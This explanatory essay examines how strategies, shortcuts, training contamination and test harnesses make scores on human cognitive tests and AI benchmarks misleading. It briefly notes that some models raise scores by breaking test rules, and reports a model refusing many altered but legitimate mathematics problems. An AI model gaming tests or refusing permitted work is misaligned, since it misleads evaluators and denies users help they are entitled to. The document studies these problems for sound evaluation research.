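The students who did not fit the model spent almost a second longer on the sentence and then responded to the picture in about half the time, as one would expect if they formed an image while reading the sentence. Picture time correlated with verbal ability in the students who fit the model and with spatial ability in those who did not, which also suggests that the two groups used different strategies. MacLeod and colleagues had sorted the students only by the pattern of their picture times across sentence types, so the sorting did not guarantee either result.

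The correlations with ability come from small samples, since only 27 students in the verbal group and 12 in the pictorial group had scores on both ability tests. With 12 students, an observed correlation of −.68 is compatible with a true value between about −.2 and −.9. The difference in times is much better supported and appeared again in a second experiment.

Correlations calculated only across the whole sample would not have revealed this. Picture times correlated between −.47 and −.58 with verbal ability and between −.46 and −.60 with spatial ability, depending on the type of sentence, which could wrongly suggest that everyone needs both abilities. Suppose that half of a sample uses a verbal method and half a pictorial one. Speed correlates .60 with verbal ability and 0 with spatial ability in the verbal half, and the other way round in the pictorial half. If the halves are otherwise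 alike, speed correlates .30 with each ability in the full sample, although neither half shows that correlation.

In the real sample, the average was even harder to interpret because students who used the pictorial method had markedly higher spatial ability than the others. Their method also gave shorter picture times. Part of the overall correlation with spatial ability therefore came from which students chose which method, not from how spatial ability helped them carry it out.

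The problem could not be detected from the reliability of the picture times, which was high (.97 and .99) because each student's speed was very consistent from trial to trial. The pictorial group had shorter picture times but took longer in total, with the two averages adding up to about 3.2 seconds per trial, compared with 2.9 seconds for the verbal group. A tester would therefore rank the pictorial group as much faster on picture time alone but slower on total time.

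Hunt and MacLeod (1978), in *The Sentence-Verification Paradigm*, used data from this task to describe a conflict between two traditions in psychology. Researchers who study differences between people usually look for smooth, linear relationships between scores. Researchers who study mental processes may find discontinuities, as when two people do the task in different ways, and a single scale of speed cannot represent that difference.

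The students might have used different methods because each could use only one. Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod (1980) tested this with 32 students over three days in *Strategy Choice and Strategy Training in Sentence-Picture Verification*. On the first day, the students did the task however they liked; 21 used the verbal method and 11 the pictorial one. They received brief instructions in one method on the second day and in the other on the third.

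The students' times changed with the instructions. Under verbal instructions, they averaged 961 ms on the sentence and 1,226 ms on the picture. Under pictorial instructions, they averaged 2,515 ms on the sentence and 559 ms on the picture. Twenty-six of the 32 students successfully adopted the pictorial method. The six who did not had all chosen the verbal method on the first day, and all scored below the median on a test of three-dimensional spatial ability.

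Most students therefore could have used either method, and their first-day times showed which one they preferred. Preference was not closely related to spatial ability: 6 of the 16 students with high spatial ability chose the pictorial method, as did 5 of the 16 with low spatial ability. But Mathews and colleagues had selected students with average verbal scores, which may have weakened the connection. *Individual differences and task format in sentence verification* (1988) reports an experiment that varied the interval between sentence and picture. Both the format and people's spatial ability influenced which strategy they used, so a small change in procedure can change what the test measures.

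### Speed and caution in conflict tasks

Some strategies concern when to answer rather than how to find the answer. In the Stroop task, people name a word's ink colour, and they take longer when the word RED is in blue ink than when it is in red. In the flanker task, they report which way a central arrow points while the arrows beside it point the same way or the opposite way. In both tasks, psychologists subtract the average response time on matching trials from that on conflicting trials, and often treat a large difference as a sign of poor control over distraction.

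The subtraction seems to cancel out a person's general speed and caution, but it does so only in part. Many psychologists model a quick decision as a build-up of evidence that continues until it reaches a threshold. A cautious person sets a high threshold and waits for more evidence. In the simplest version, without any randomness,

decision time = threshold ÷ rate at which evidence builds up

Suppose two people are equally good at ignoring distractions. For both, evidence builds up at 0.20 units per millisecond on matching trials and 0.16 on conflicting trials. One sets a threshold of 40 units and the other sets it at 60.

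| | Matching trials | Conflicting trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 40 | 200 ms | 250 ms | 50 ms |
| Threshold of 60 | 300 ms | 375 ms | 75 ms |

The cautious person's difference is 50% larger, so she appears to have worse control. Slow processing has a similar effect. If both rates fall by a fifth and the threshold stays at 40, the difference rises from 50 to about 63 ms.

Real evidence is noisy, so a person with a low threshold will also make more mistakes, especially when the distraction favours the wrong answer. The hurried person may therefore score better than the cautious one on response time but worse on accuracy. Neither score measures control alone, and a habit of hurrying or waiting can produce a consistent difference in both.

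Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability in Conflict Tasks*, used a more realistic model to separate these influences, one in which the pull of distracting information rises and then fades during a trial. They fitted it to seven datasets in which people had done two or more conflict tasks, including Stroop and flanker tasks. The model separately estimated each person's caution, processing speed and handling of conflict.

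People who were cautious on one task tended to be cautious on another, and processing speed was also correlated across tasks. Estimates of how people handled conflict were almost uncorrelated between tasks. Hedge and colleagues simulated people whose control was either related or unrelated across tasks. In these simulations, shared caution and speed could make the ordinary difference scores correlate at least as strongly as shared control did.

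A correlation between Stroop and flanker scores is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to resist distraction, unless researchers account for speed and caution. The near-zero correlations do not prove that no such ability exists, because estimates of conflict handling can be imprecise, which pushes correlations towards zero. The tasks may also require different kinds of control.

### Reading questions without the passage

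A multiple-choice reading test is meant to measure how well people understand a passage, but the questions and options also contain clues to the answers. Suppose a question asks for the author's attitude to a new theory of bird migration, and the options are "furious contempt", "cautious interest", "complete boredom", "blind devotion" and "personal envy". A student who has not read the passage can guess that a test developer is more likely to have chosen one expressing cautious interest. If the next question asks why the theory "fails to explain the behaviour of young birds", she also learns that the author had reservations.

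Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, gave students SAT reading questions without the passages. Each question had five options, so guessing would give about 20% correct, but the students scored well above that. They must have used general knowledge, the wording of the options, or connections between questions.

Clues in the questions could affect ordinary scores even if everyone reads the passage. Suppose two students each understand the passages well enough to answer 20 questions on a 40-question test. On the other 20, one guesses blindly and gets 4 right, while the other uses clues in the questions and gets 8 right. They score 24 (60%) and 28 (70%), although they understood the passages equally well.

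The experiment shows that students can answer some questions this way, but not how often they do so when they have the passage. A student who would rely on clues if she had nothing else may simply look up the answer. Some of the skills involved may also belong to reading. To infer an author's position from several questions, a student has to understand the questions and notice what they imply. As with span, whether this counts against the test depends on what the tester claims to measure. (Researchers now make the same check on AI benchmarks by removing the material that a system is supposed to need.)

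### When practice teaches a method

Strategies can also distort measures of improvement. In an *n-back* task, people see a stream of items and say whether each one matches the item *n* steps earlier. They could improve by finding a better way to do the task, without any increase in working memory capacity. Some researchers have argued that this kind of training, which several companies sell, does increase capacity. If so, people who improve should also do better on other tasks that need working memory.

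Laine and colleagues taught young adults a visual strategy for the n-back task. For the 3-back sequence 1, 8, 3, 2, 8, 6, a person pictures 1-8-3 on one line with 2-8-6 underneath and sees that only the 8s match. The person then drops the upper line and starts a new one below. After 30 minutes of practice, people taught this strategy showed gains similar to those that usually take five weeks of training.

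Forsberg, Fellman and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy mediation in working memory training in younger and older adults*, repeated the experiment online with 60 younger adults (average age 22.5) and 60 older adults (average age 69). Participants took a set of memory tests, practised an n-back task with digits for half an hour two days later, and repeated the tests two days after that. Half of each age group learned the visual strategy before practising. During practice, *n* rose when people did well and fell when they made too many mistakes.

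In the strategy groups, 6 of 31 younger adults and 11 of 30 older adults said they had not used the strategy they were instructed to use, and Forsberg and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. The table gives the average highest level that the remaining participants reached.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults, no strategy taught | 4.28 | 5.52 |
| Younger adults, visual strategy | 4.04 | 6.75 |
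| Older adults, no strategy taught | 3.10 | 3.83 |
| Older adults, visual strategy | 2.79 | 3.95 |

Among younger adults, the strategy group gained 2.7 levels and the control group 1.2. The difference was smaller among older adults, who seemed to find the strategy harder to use. Older adults' average level across the test, unlike their highest level, rose no more with the strategy than without it.

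The advantage carried over only to a very similar task. People who had learned the strategy improved more on a 3-back task with colours. On a 3-back task with letters, their advantage was moderate (0.50 standard deviations) but not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. They gained no significant advantage in digit span, in recalling the last four digits of a sequence, or in updating a row of digits as some of them changed. These tasks used digits, as the practice had, but they did not involve comparing one set of digits with another, so the visual strategy did not help.

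The exclusions weaken the case, because random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but removing people from only one of them can undo this. Those who managed to use the strategy might have improved more even without it. It is somewhat reassuring that they had not scored differently from the excluded participants before the practice. But when Forsberg and colleagues included everyone, the strategy groups no longer had a significant advantage in the highest digit level or the colour task. Including everyone also introduces a bias, since it counts people who never used the strategy as if they had. It therefore measures the effect of teaching a strategy, which is probably smaller than the effect of using one.

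People who were not given a strategy often found one themselves. Among the 58 control participants with complete reports, those who grouped the digits reached higher levels than those who reported no strategy. Participants who described their methods in more detail also tended to do better across the n-back tasks. As with span, it is unclear from these reports whether strategies improved performance or better performers were more likely to use them. Motivated people may also describe their methods more fully.

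Forsberg and colleagues also describe a later experiment in which younger adults trained with the same strategy for four weeks. The strategy's advantage appeared mostly in the first session, possibly because people who received no instruction had time to develop their own methods. If so, strategy also contributes to gains in ordinary training. Half an hour of practice is unlikely to enlarge anyone's capacity, so neither result rules out that a longer programme does. To show that it does, researchers would need to find improvement on several tasks where the practised method is useless.

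## Benchmark items AI systems can answer without the ability named

AI systems can also reach an answer in more than one way. Here, a strategy is a procedure the system learned in training or one the prompt induces, and it need not involve choice.

A multiple-choice item might ask for 17 × 24 and offer 401, 403, 407 and 408. One language model might pick 408 because it is the only even number. This is a *shortcut*, a way to reach the scored answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. A second model might reproduce the answer because the item was in its training data. A third might work out 20 × 24 and subtract 3 × 24, which is a sound method even though the test developer expected long multiplication.

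All three models get the item right, so a tester has to change the item to tell them apart.

| How the model answers | Same sum, but every option is even | New sum, and only the right option is even |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the only even number | Has to guess | Right |
| Recalls that the answer is 408 | Right | Has to guess |
| Computes 20 × 24 − 3 × 24, and likewise for other sums | Right | Right |

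Testing a system on a new sum shows whether it was recalling the answer to the old one, but not whether it was using a shortcut, because both sums contain the same clue. In real benchmarks, researchers rarely know in advance which clue to remove.

### Answering from the options alone

Language models can answer some multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, much as students can answer some reading questions without the passage. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks: one of science questions, one of exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), and one that tests common sense (HellaSwag). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter. The largest difference was for LLaMA-2 on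 HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right, 33 percentage points above that baseline. People had written HellaSwag's right answers and a language model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have shown which answers were right.

To test for recall, Balepur and colleagues showed the models each question with four copies of the right answer and asked for the letter. Only a model that had memorised the letter could beat the baseline, and the models almost never did. This test would not detect a model that remembered the wording of the answer but not its letter. They also had the models judge each option separately. On the science questions and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options at once, which suggests that they had been comparing options, as one might to pick out the only even number.

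Some correct answers may have come from inferring the missing question. When the researchers asked LLaMA-2 to guess the missing science question and then answer its own guess, it wrote a sensible question and chose the right option in 43 cases. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original. A model that can reconstruct a question from four options must know something about the subject, so a correct answer without the question does not always come from a superficial clue.

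These models are now old, but newer benchmarks have the same problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Options per item | Blind guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
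| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |

Efforts to improve a benchmark can make the clues stronger. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag on which models prompted without the question were less accurate. Yet the trained model did better on it than on HellaSwag, where it scored 87%. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which should make guessing harder, but a language model wrote the extra wrong answers, and the trained model beat chance by more than it did on MMLU.

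The trained model's results show that the clues exist, but not that other models rely on them when they can see the question. Without that training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

If a system does rely on such clues, they could change its rank. Suppose that one system knows the answers to 60% of the MMLU-Pro questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Another knows only 50%, but on the rest it uses clues in the options and gets 41% right:

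first system = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64%

second system = 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.41 = 70.5%

The system that knows less wins.

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options from multiple-choice questions. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the correct one. The researchers tested this on difficult mathematics problems whose answers software can check, using Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with the software. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Matching scored 0.97 and ordinary multiple choice 0.26. In 85% of its errors, multiple choice gave the model credit for a problem it could not solve without the options.

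They also tested a format in which the model judged each option separately as true or false. This format put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the format's agreement with the software's grading was only 0.43. Two formats can thus produce almost the same score while crediting different problems.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to write their own answers, and some models changed rank. The drop does not measure how much the models had used shortcuts, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, and a model that checks each option against the question is using what it knows. The comparison also covers only questions with a single clear answer, a restriction that removed more than half of the original questions and favoured science and mathematics.

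### Right answers from unintended rules

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of 480 simpler puzzles of the same kind, organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". François Chollet created ARC to measure a humanlike form of fluid intelligence, but the usual score counts only correct grids.

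Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to state their rule as well as produce the grid, then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. They did the same for rules that people had written in an earlier study.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right colour, but its rule was to return the second smallest of the rarest digits. The order of the digits meant nothing in the puzzle, but it happened to fit the examples.

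OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right when it could also run code, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about the same share for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The researchers couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct grids, and excluding those raises the figure for people to 9%. People also saw pictures instead of digits. Some of them might have used the digits too if they had been given them, so the format may explain part of the gap.

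A stated rule may not describe how a model found its answer, just as people's reports of their memory strategies may be incomplete. Beger and colleagues found that the grids followed from the stated rules in 92% to 98% of the number-grid cases they could assess. This makes the rules useful evidence, although a model could still find a grid one way and describe a different rule that fits it.

When the models received images, the share of correct grids underestimated their grasp of the concepts, whereas it overestimated it in the other format. With code, o3 produced only 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often seems to have understood the rule and then misread the image or drawn the answer incorrectly.

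Some rules are hard to classify as intended or unintended. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The researchers list this rule as unintended because it checks whether cells are connected instead of testing for containment. But many mathematicians would accept a definition that says a point is outside a closed shape if a path leads from it to the edge without crossing the shape.

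Gemini's rule and the intended concept give different results on other grids. If the container has a small gap, the rule would treat an object as outside it, but a person might still say the object is inside, depending on what "inside" means. The rule would also leave a magenta dot in the middle of a solid three-by-three block that should disappear, because the central cell touches only magenta. This is a real weakness, since the rule applies to single cells and not to whole objects. Whether the rule is a shortcut therefore depends partly on which grids the test is supposed to represent.

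### Items a system may have seen in training

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which may include public benchmarks and their answers, so a high score could come partly from recall. Researchers often check for this by writing new items of the same kind and comparing scores on the new and original items.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts and checked them by hand. Eight open-weight models averaged 54% on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. The models could have recalled the original puzzles, but the gap could also arise because the new ones are harder. For example, the original puzzles usually show a count as a separate bar, while many new ones show it as coloured stripes laid over the grid. The models ranked in a similar order on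 both sets, so if recall raised the old scores, it did not change the ranking much.

In a cleaner test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC grids with symbols such as "?" and "&" but kept the rules of the puzzles the same, so harder puzzles could not explain a drop in accuracy. They tested GPT-5.2 twice with digits and twice with symbols. On the first edition of ARC, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in the other. On the harder second edition, its average accuracy fell from 23% to 15%.

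The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles fitted the model too closely to digits. The model may also have lost numerical shortcuts like the one in Claude's rule, or it may simply process tables of digits better than tables of punctuation. It still solved more than 60% of the first edition's puzzles when they were written in symbols, which word-for-word recall of digit grids can hardly explain.

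Faulty items are a separate problem from exposure in training. They usually lower the scores of capable systems, whereas exposure raises scores. One ConceptARC puzzle has a misplaced cell in an example, so a system that reasons correctly may fail it. Removing that puzzle changed the scores by less than one percentage point. Mondorf and colleagues found inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of the puzzles they first generated, and corrected them. The two problems can also occur together, since a system that gives an incorrect official answer may well have seen it before.

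### Changing the problem or the task

Researchers have altered school mathematics problems more than other benchmark items. For the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

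In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 of the models. They objected that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because if the original is hard for a model, its variants probably are too. Their statistical analysis therefore gave each problem its own baseline difficulty, and only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy.

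The new versions also contained larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, about half of the significant results disappeared. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompts, two of which asked for a short program instead of a written solution. Multiplying large numbers badly is a real weakness, but a different one from having memorised the original problem.

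A non-significant result does not prove that the model did equally well on both versions, and 100 original problems may be too few to detect a small drop. The re-evaluation also left out the GSM-Symbolic tests in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses to the problems, where a single extra clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

Newer models seem less sensitive to such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, collapsed when the problems included distracting material. The stronger models handled most changes of wording and format.

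The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 alterations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most closed commercial models held up well, but open-weight models lost much of their accuracy when the text was distorted or laid out as a visual pattern. All the models did fairly well when only words were substituted. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered problems. Someone who saw only the scores might mistake those refusals for failures of reasoning.

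A tester can also keep the puzzle and change what the system has to do with its rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models on 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides producing the usual output grid, a model had to write a program for the rule, say which of five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a wrong pair and work backwards from an output to an input. The models got 63% to 89% of the usual grids right, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

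Some of that drop is expected arithmetically, because a model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. But the ranking of two models also reversed. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on the usual grids, 73% to 63%, but passed all five tests on 21% of the puzzles, compared with 39% for Kimi. The usual score evidently did not reflect how flexibly each model could use the rules.

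On 50 new puzzles, the five models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The developers of at least two AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, have reported training on the public puzzles, which may have raised scores on those puzzles. But the new puzzles were probably also harder, and the researchers had tested only on their own team whether people could solve them.

### What repeated runs can show

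Developers often run a model several times on a benchmark and report the average. Each run uses the same weights (the numbers fixed in training), prompt and items. As with repeated span tests, averaging removes most of the random error, which here comes from chance in how a language model generates text. It does not remove the effect of a shortcut, because a shortcut recurs across runs as reliably as an ability does.

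A stable score doesn't show that a model used the same method each time. Beger and colleagues ran their three models three times on 48 puzzles. Overall accuracy and the proportions of intended, unintended and wrong rules hardly changed from run to run. But the models gave the same kind of rule in all three runs on only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. Inconsistent classification by the human annotators may explain some of this, since pairs of annotators agreed on only 85% of the rules they both classified. Pairs of runs agreed less often, on 66% to 71% of the puzzles, so the models' rules probably varied too.

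Similar totals can make a model look more consistent than it is. In the *PotARCin* experiments, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same. If its successes had been spread at random, the two runs would have shared about 87 (185 × 188 ÷ 400). The overlap was well above that, but about a fifth of the successes in each run did not repeat in the other.

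Testing a model on new versions of an item is more informative than rerunning the old one. Mondorf and colleagues gave models ten test grids for every puzzle, all following the same rule. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had either fully understood each rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten on about 63% of the puzzles and none on the rest. If it had instead had a 63% chance of solving each grid, independent of the others, it would have solved all ten on about 1%. The results lie between these extremes, as one would expect if the model often found a rule that worked for only some grids, or if it knew the rule but made mistakes in drawing the grids.

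An experiment with a much smaller model suggests that partial rules come from having too few examples. Trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, the model solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it solved all ten on 58%. Three examples often fit several rules, and additional examples eliminate many of the rules that fit only those three.

### When a method carries over to new items

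A defender of benchmarks can argue that a method that works on new and varied items is itself a capability, even if the developer didn't expect it. A model that computes 17 × 24 as 20 × 24 − 3 × 24 would still get full credit. Similarly, if a system can solve any new containment puzzle by tracing paths to the edge of the grid, it is hard to deny that it can solve them.

Using new items is not enough, however. Chandak and colleagues tested their small model on GoldenSwag items it had not seen, and it still got 93% without reading the questions. The new items came from the same benchmark and contained the same kinds of clue. The defender's argument therefore depends on changing whatever a shortcut might exploit. For GoldenSwag, that means removing the options or writing the right and wrong ones in the same way.

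The best support for the defender comes from tasks on which familiar patterns lead to wrong answers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with unusual rules to five models, without giving examples of correct output. They collected 50 outputs from each model for every rule. In all three families of tasks, the outputs shifted in the direction the instructions required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. A model could not have recalled these answers or copied them from examples in the prompt.

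Performance varied widely between the models, and the researchers have so far published results for only some of their rules. They claim only that models can, at least under some conditions, follow the meaning of an instruction when it conflicts with familiar patterns of words. This rebuts the claim that language models can never do more than reproduce superficial patterns, but it doesn't show that a particular benchmark score came from more than reproducing such patterns.

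Mondorf and colleagues also found some evidence inside a model, by examining the numerical state of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's examples. They measured how often two puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had more similar states than two that required different operations. The figure reached 73% in the middle of the network, compared with 50% expected by chance. It was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so visual similarity does not seem to explain the result.

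The model therefore represents something about operations that is common to many puzzles, which would be unexpected if it relied on a collection of unrelated tricks. But the similarity was weaker, at 65%, for the concepts that ConceptARC is supposed to test, such as "inside and outside". The researchers also have not shown that the model uses these representations to produce its answers. They suggest testing this by altering a puzzle's representation and seeing whether the answer changes.

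## How approach, effort and surrounding software change an AI system's score

A model can get different scores on the same items depending on its instructions, how much it may write and what the surrounding software lets it keep from one step to the next. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability the benchmark is named after. Some models also raise their scores by breaking the rules of the test.

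### Low scores on a memory test

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 on an n-back task. The model received 24 letters one at a time and had to answer "m" whenever a letter matched the one *n* steps back. The researchers scored it with d′, which measures how well the answers separate matches from non-matches. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and favouring one answer does not by itself raise it. They defined the model's capacity as the value of *n* at which d′ falls to about 1. GPT-3.5 reached that point at about 3-back, where people's performance also typically drops. The researchers concluded that the model had a working memory limit strikingly similar to that of humans, and proposed n-back tasks as a benchmark.

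In an n-back task, a person has to remember the recent letters, while a language model can look back at any letter because the whole sequence is in its input. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that weaker models were failing because they were doing a different task. They had each model name the earlier letter before saying whether it matched the current one. If the letters are K, T, K and the task is 2-back, the model should compare the last K with the first, so a model that names T is doing 1-back instead. The table gives the share of letters that four of the models named correctly.

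| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

On the 2-back and 3-back tasks, Qwen named the letter one step back almost every time, even after seeing a full demonstration. It also never got two answers in a row right in ten short practice sequences with feedback. Hu and Lewis point out that if a person made such systematic errors, we would conclude they had misunderstood the task.

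Gemma began the 2-back task correctly, but by about halfway through it was giving more 1-back than 2-back answers. Each answer became part of the input for the next letter, so mistakes could build on each other. When Hu and Lewis filled in the earlier answers with 1-back responses, Gemma favoured 1-back even more. They report that GPT-3.5 drifted in a similar way. Gemma's average score therefore combined answers to the assigned task with answers to an easier one, which makes it a poor estimate of memory capacity.

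Misunderstanding does not explain every failure, however. Llama 3.1 70B mostly kept to the right task, but the share of letters it named correctly fell to 57% on 10-back. It rose to 72% when the prompt included worked examples of every task from 1-back to 10-back. (The ordinary score hides how much the model had declined. Only 8 of the 24 letters were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right 67% of the time, and Llama scored 72% without the extra examples.)

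*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) reports a later experiment that prevented mistakes from accumulating by showing models the correct answer for every earlier letter. The 15 models still got worse as *n* grew, with the median d′ falling from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.52 on 6-back. Gong also checked which version of the task best fitted each model's answers. It differed from the assigned version in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models on 4-back or harder. Drift to another version of the task therefore cannot explain most of the decline in these models.

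Most of the false matches involved letters that had appeared one step too early or too late. On 2-back, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of these, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations could detect almost perfectly whether the repeated letter was in the right position. The models had computed the position but made little use of it in their answers.

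To test whether other letters were interfering with the decision, Gong weakened the model's internal record of which letters they were. This raised d′ in 42 of 43 cases, typically by 0.60. On the 3-back task, the largest model's d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38. Sharpening the model's attention typically added only 0.05. Weakening the record of the other letters requires knowing which letter is the right one, so it identifies a cause of the errors but is not a practical way to prevent them.

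Whether these low scores reflect a small capacity depends on how capacity is defined. If it is the amount of information a model can store, n-back does not measure it, because the letters stay in the input. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that models with between 0.6 billion and over 600 billion parameters retrieve less accurately as interfering information builds up, and treats resistance to interference as working memory capacity. By that definition, n-back scores can be informative, provided the model is doing the assigned task. The limit does not seem inherent in the type of network, though. Gong trained small two-layer networks on n-back alone, and the best showed no decline up to 6-back.

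### Knowing the method or writing out every move

In 2025, researchers had a similar dispute about the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves:

10 disks: 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves

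15 disks: 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, stop solving the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles beyond a certain size. Critics replied that the models had run out of room to write the answer. If each move takes ten tokens (words or word fragments), the solution for 10 disks takes about 10,000 tokens and for 15 about 330,000.

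*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports what it calls a preliminary test, in which several models were asked to write a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This suggests that the models knew the method, but not that they could have carried it out, since a computer running the program would generate the 32,767 moves. The models may also have recalled the program, because it is a standard textbook example.

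The output limit does not seem to be the main problem either. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun with a budget of 30,000 tokens, in which no model ran out of tokens. But according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models tend to write shorter, incomplete answers on large puzzles, which could mean that they give up early on solutions that would not fit. Counting only the answers that hit the limit would miss this.

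Some failures happen long before length becomes a problem. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempting a 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle whose full solution takes only 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished.

Even a model that understands the method may slip occasionally, and a long solution gives it more chances to do so. Suppose it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and that one error spoils the solution. If errors are independent, its chances of solving the whole puzzle are:

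7 disks: 0.999^127 = 88%

10 disks: 0.999^1,023 = 36%

15 disks: 0.999^32,767 = less than one in a trillion

Scores can therefore collapse as the puzzle grows even though the model is equally good at each move. *The Illusion of Thinking* tests one possible source of mistakes, which is that language models usually choose each token partly at random. The researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It then failed at 8 disks, whereas with random choices it solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and failed at 9. Random choices were evidently not the cause. A model can still make mistakes without them, but it will make the same mistake every time on the same puzzle.

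The researchers also note that models failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Critics answer that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so a model might make over 100 of them correctly but struggle with a shorter puzzle that needs more planning. The river-crossing failure is therefore better evidence of a limit on planning than the failure on 10 disks, which may only show that a model cannot carry out a long procedure without error. That weakness matters when someone needs the model to process a thousand entries itself rather than write a program to do it.

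### The same model in different software

A *harness* is the software that supplies an AI model's prompts, tools, memory and limits during a test. It has had an especially large effect on scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number people needed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described two problems with the official harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score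 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

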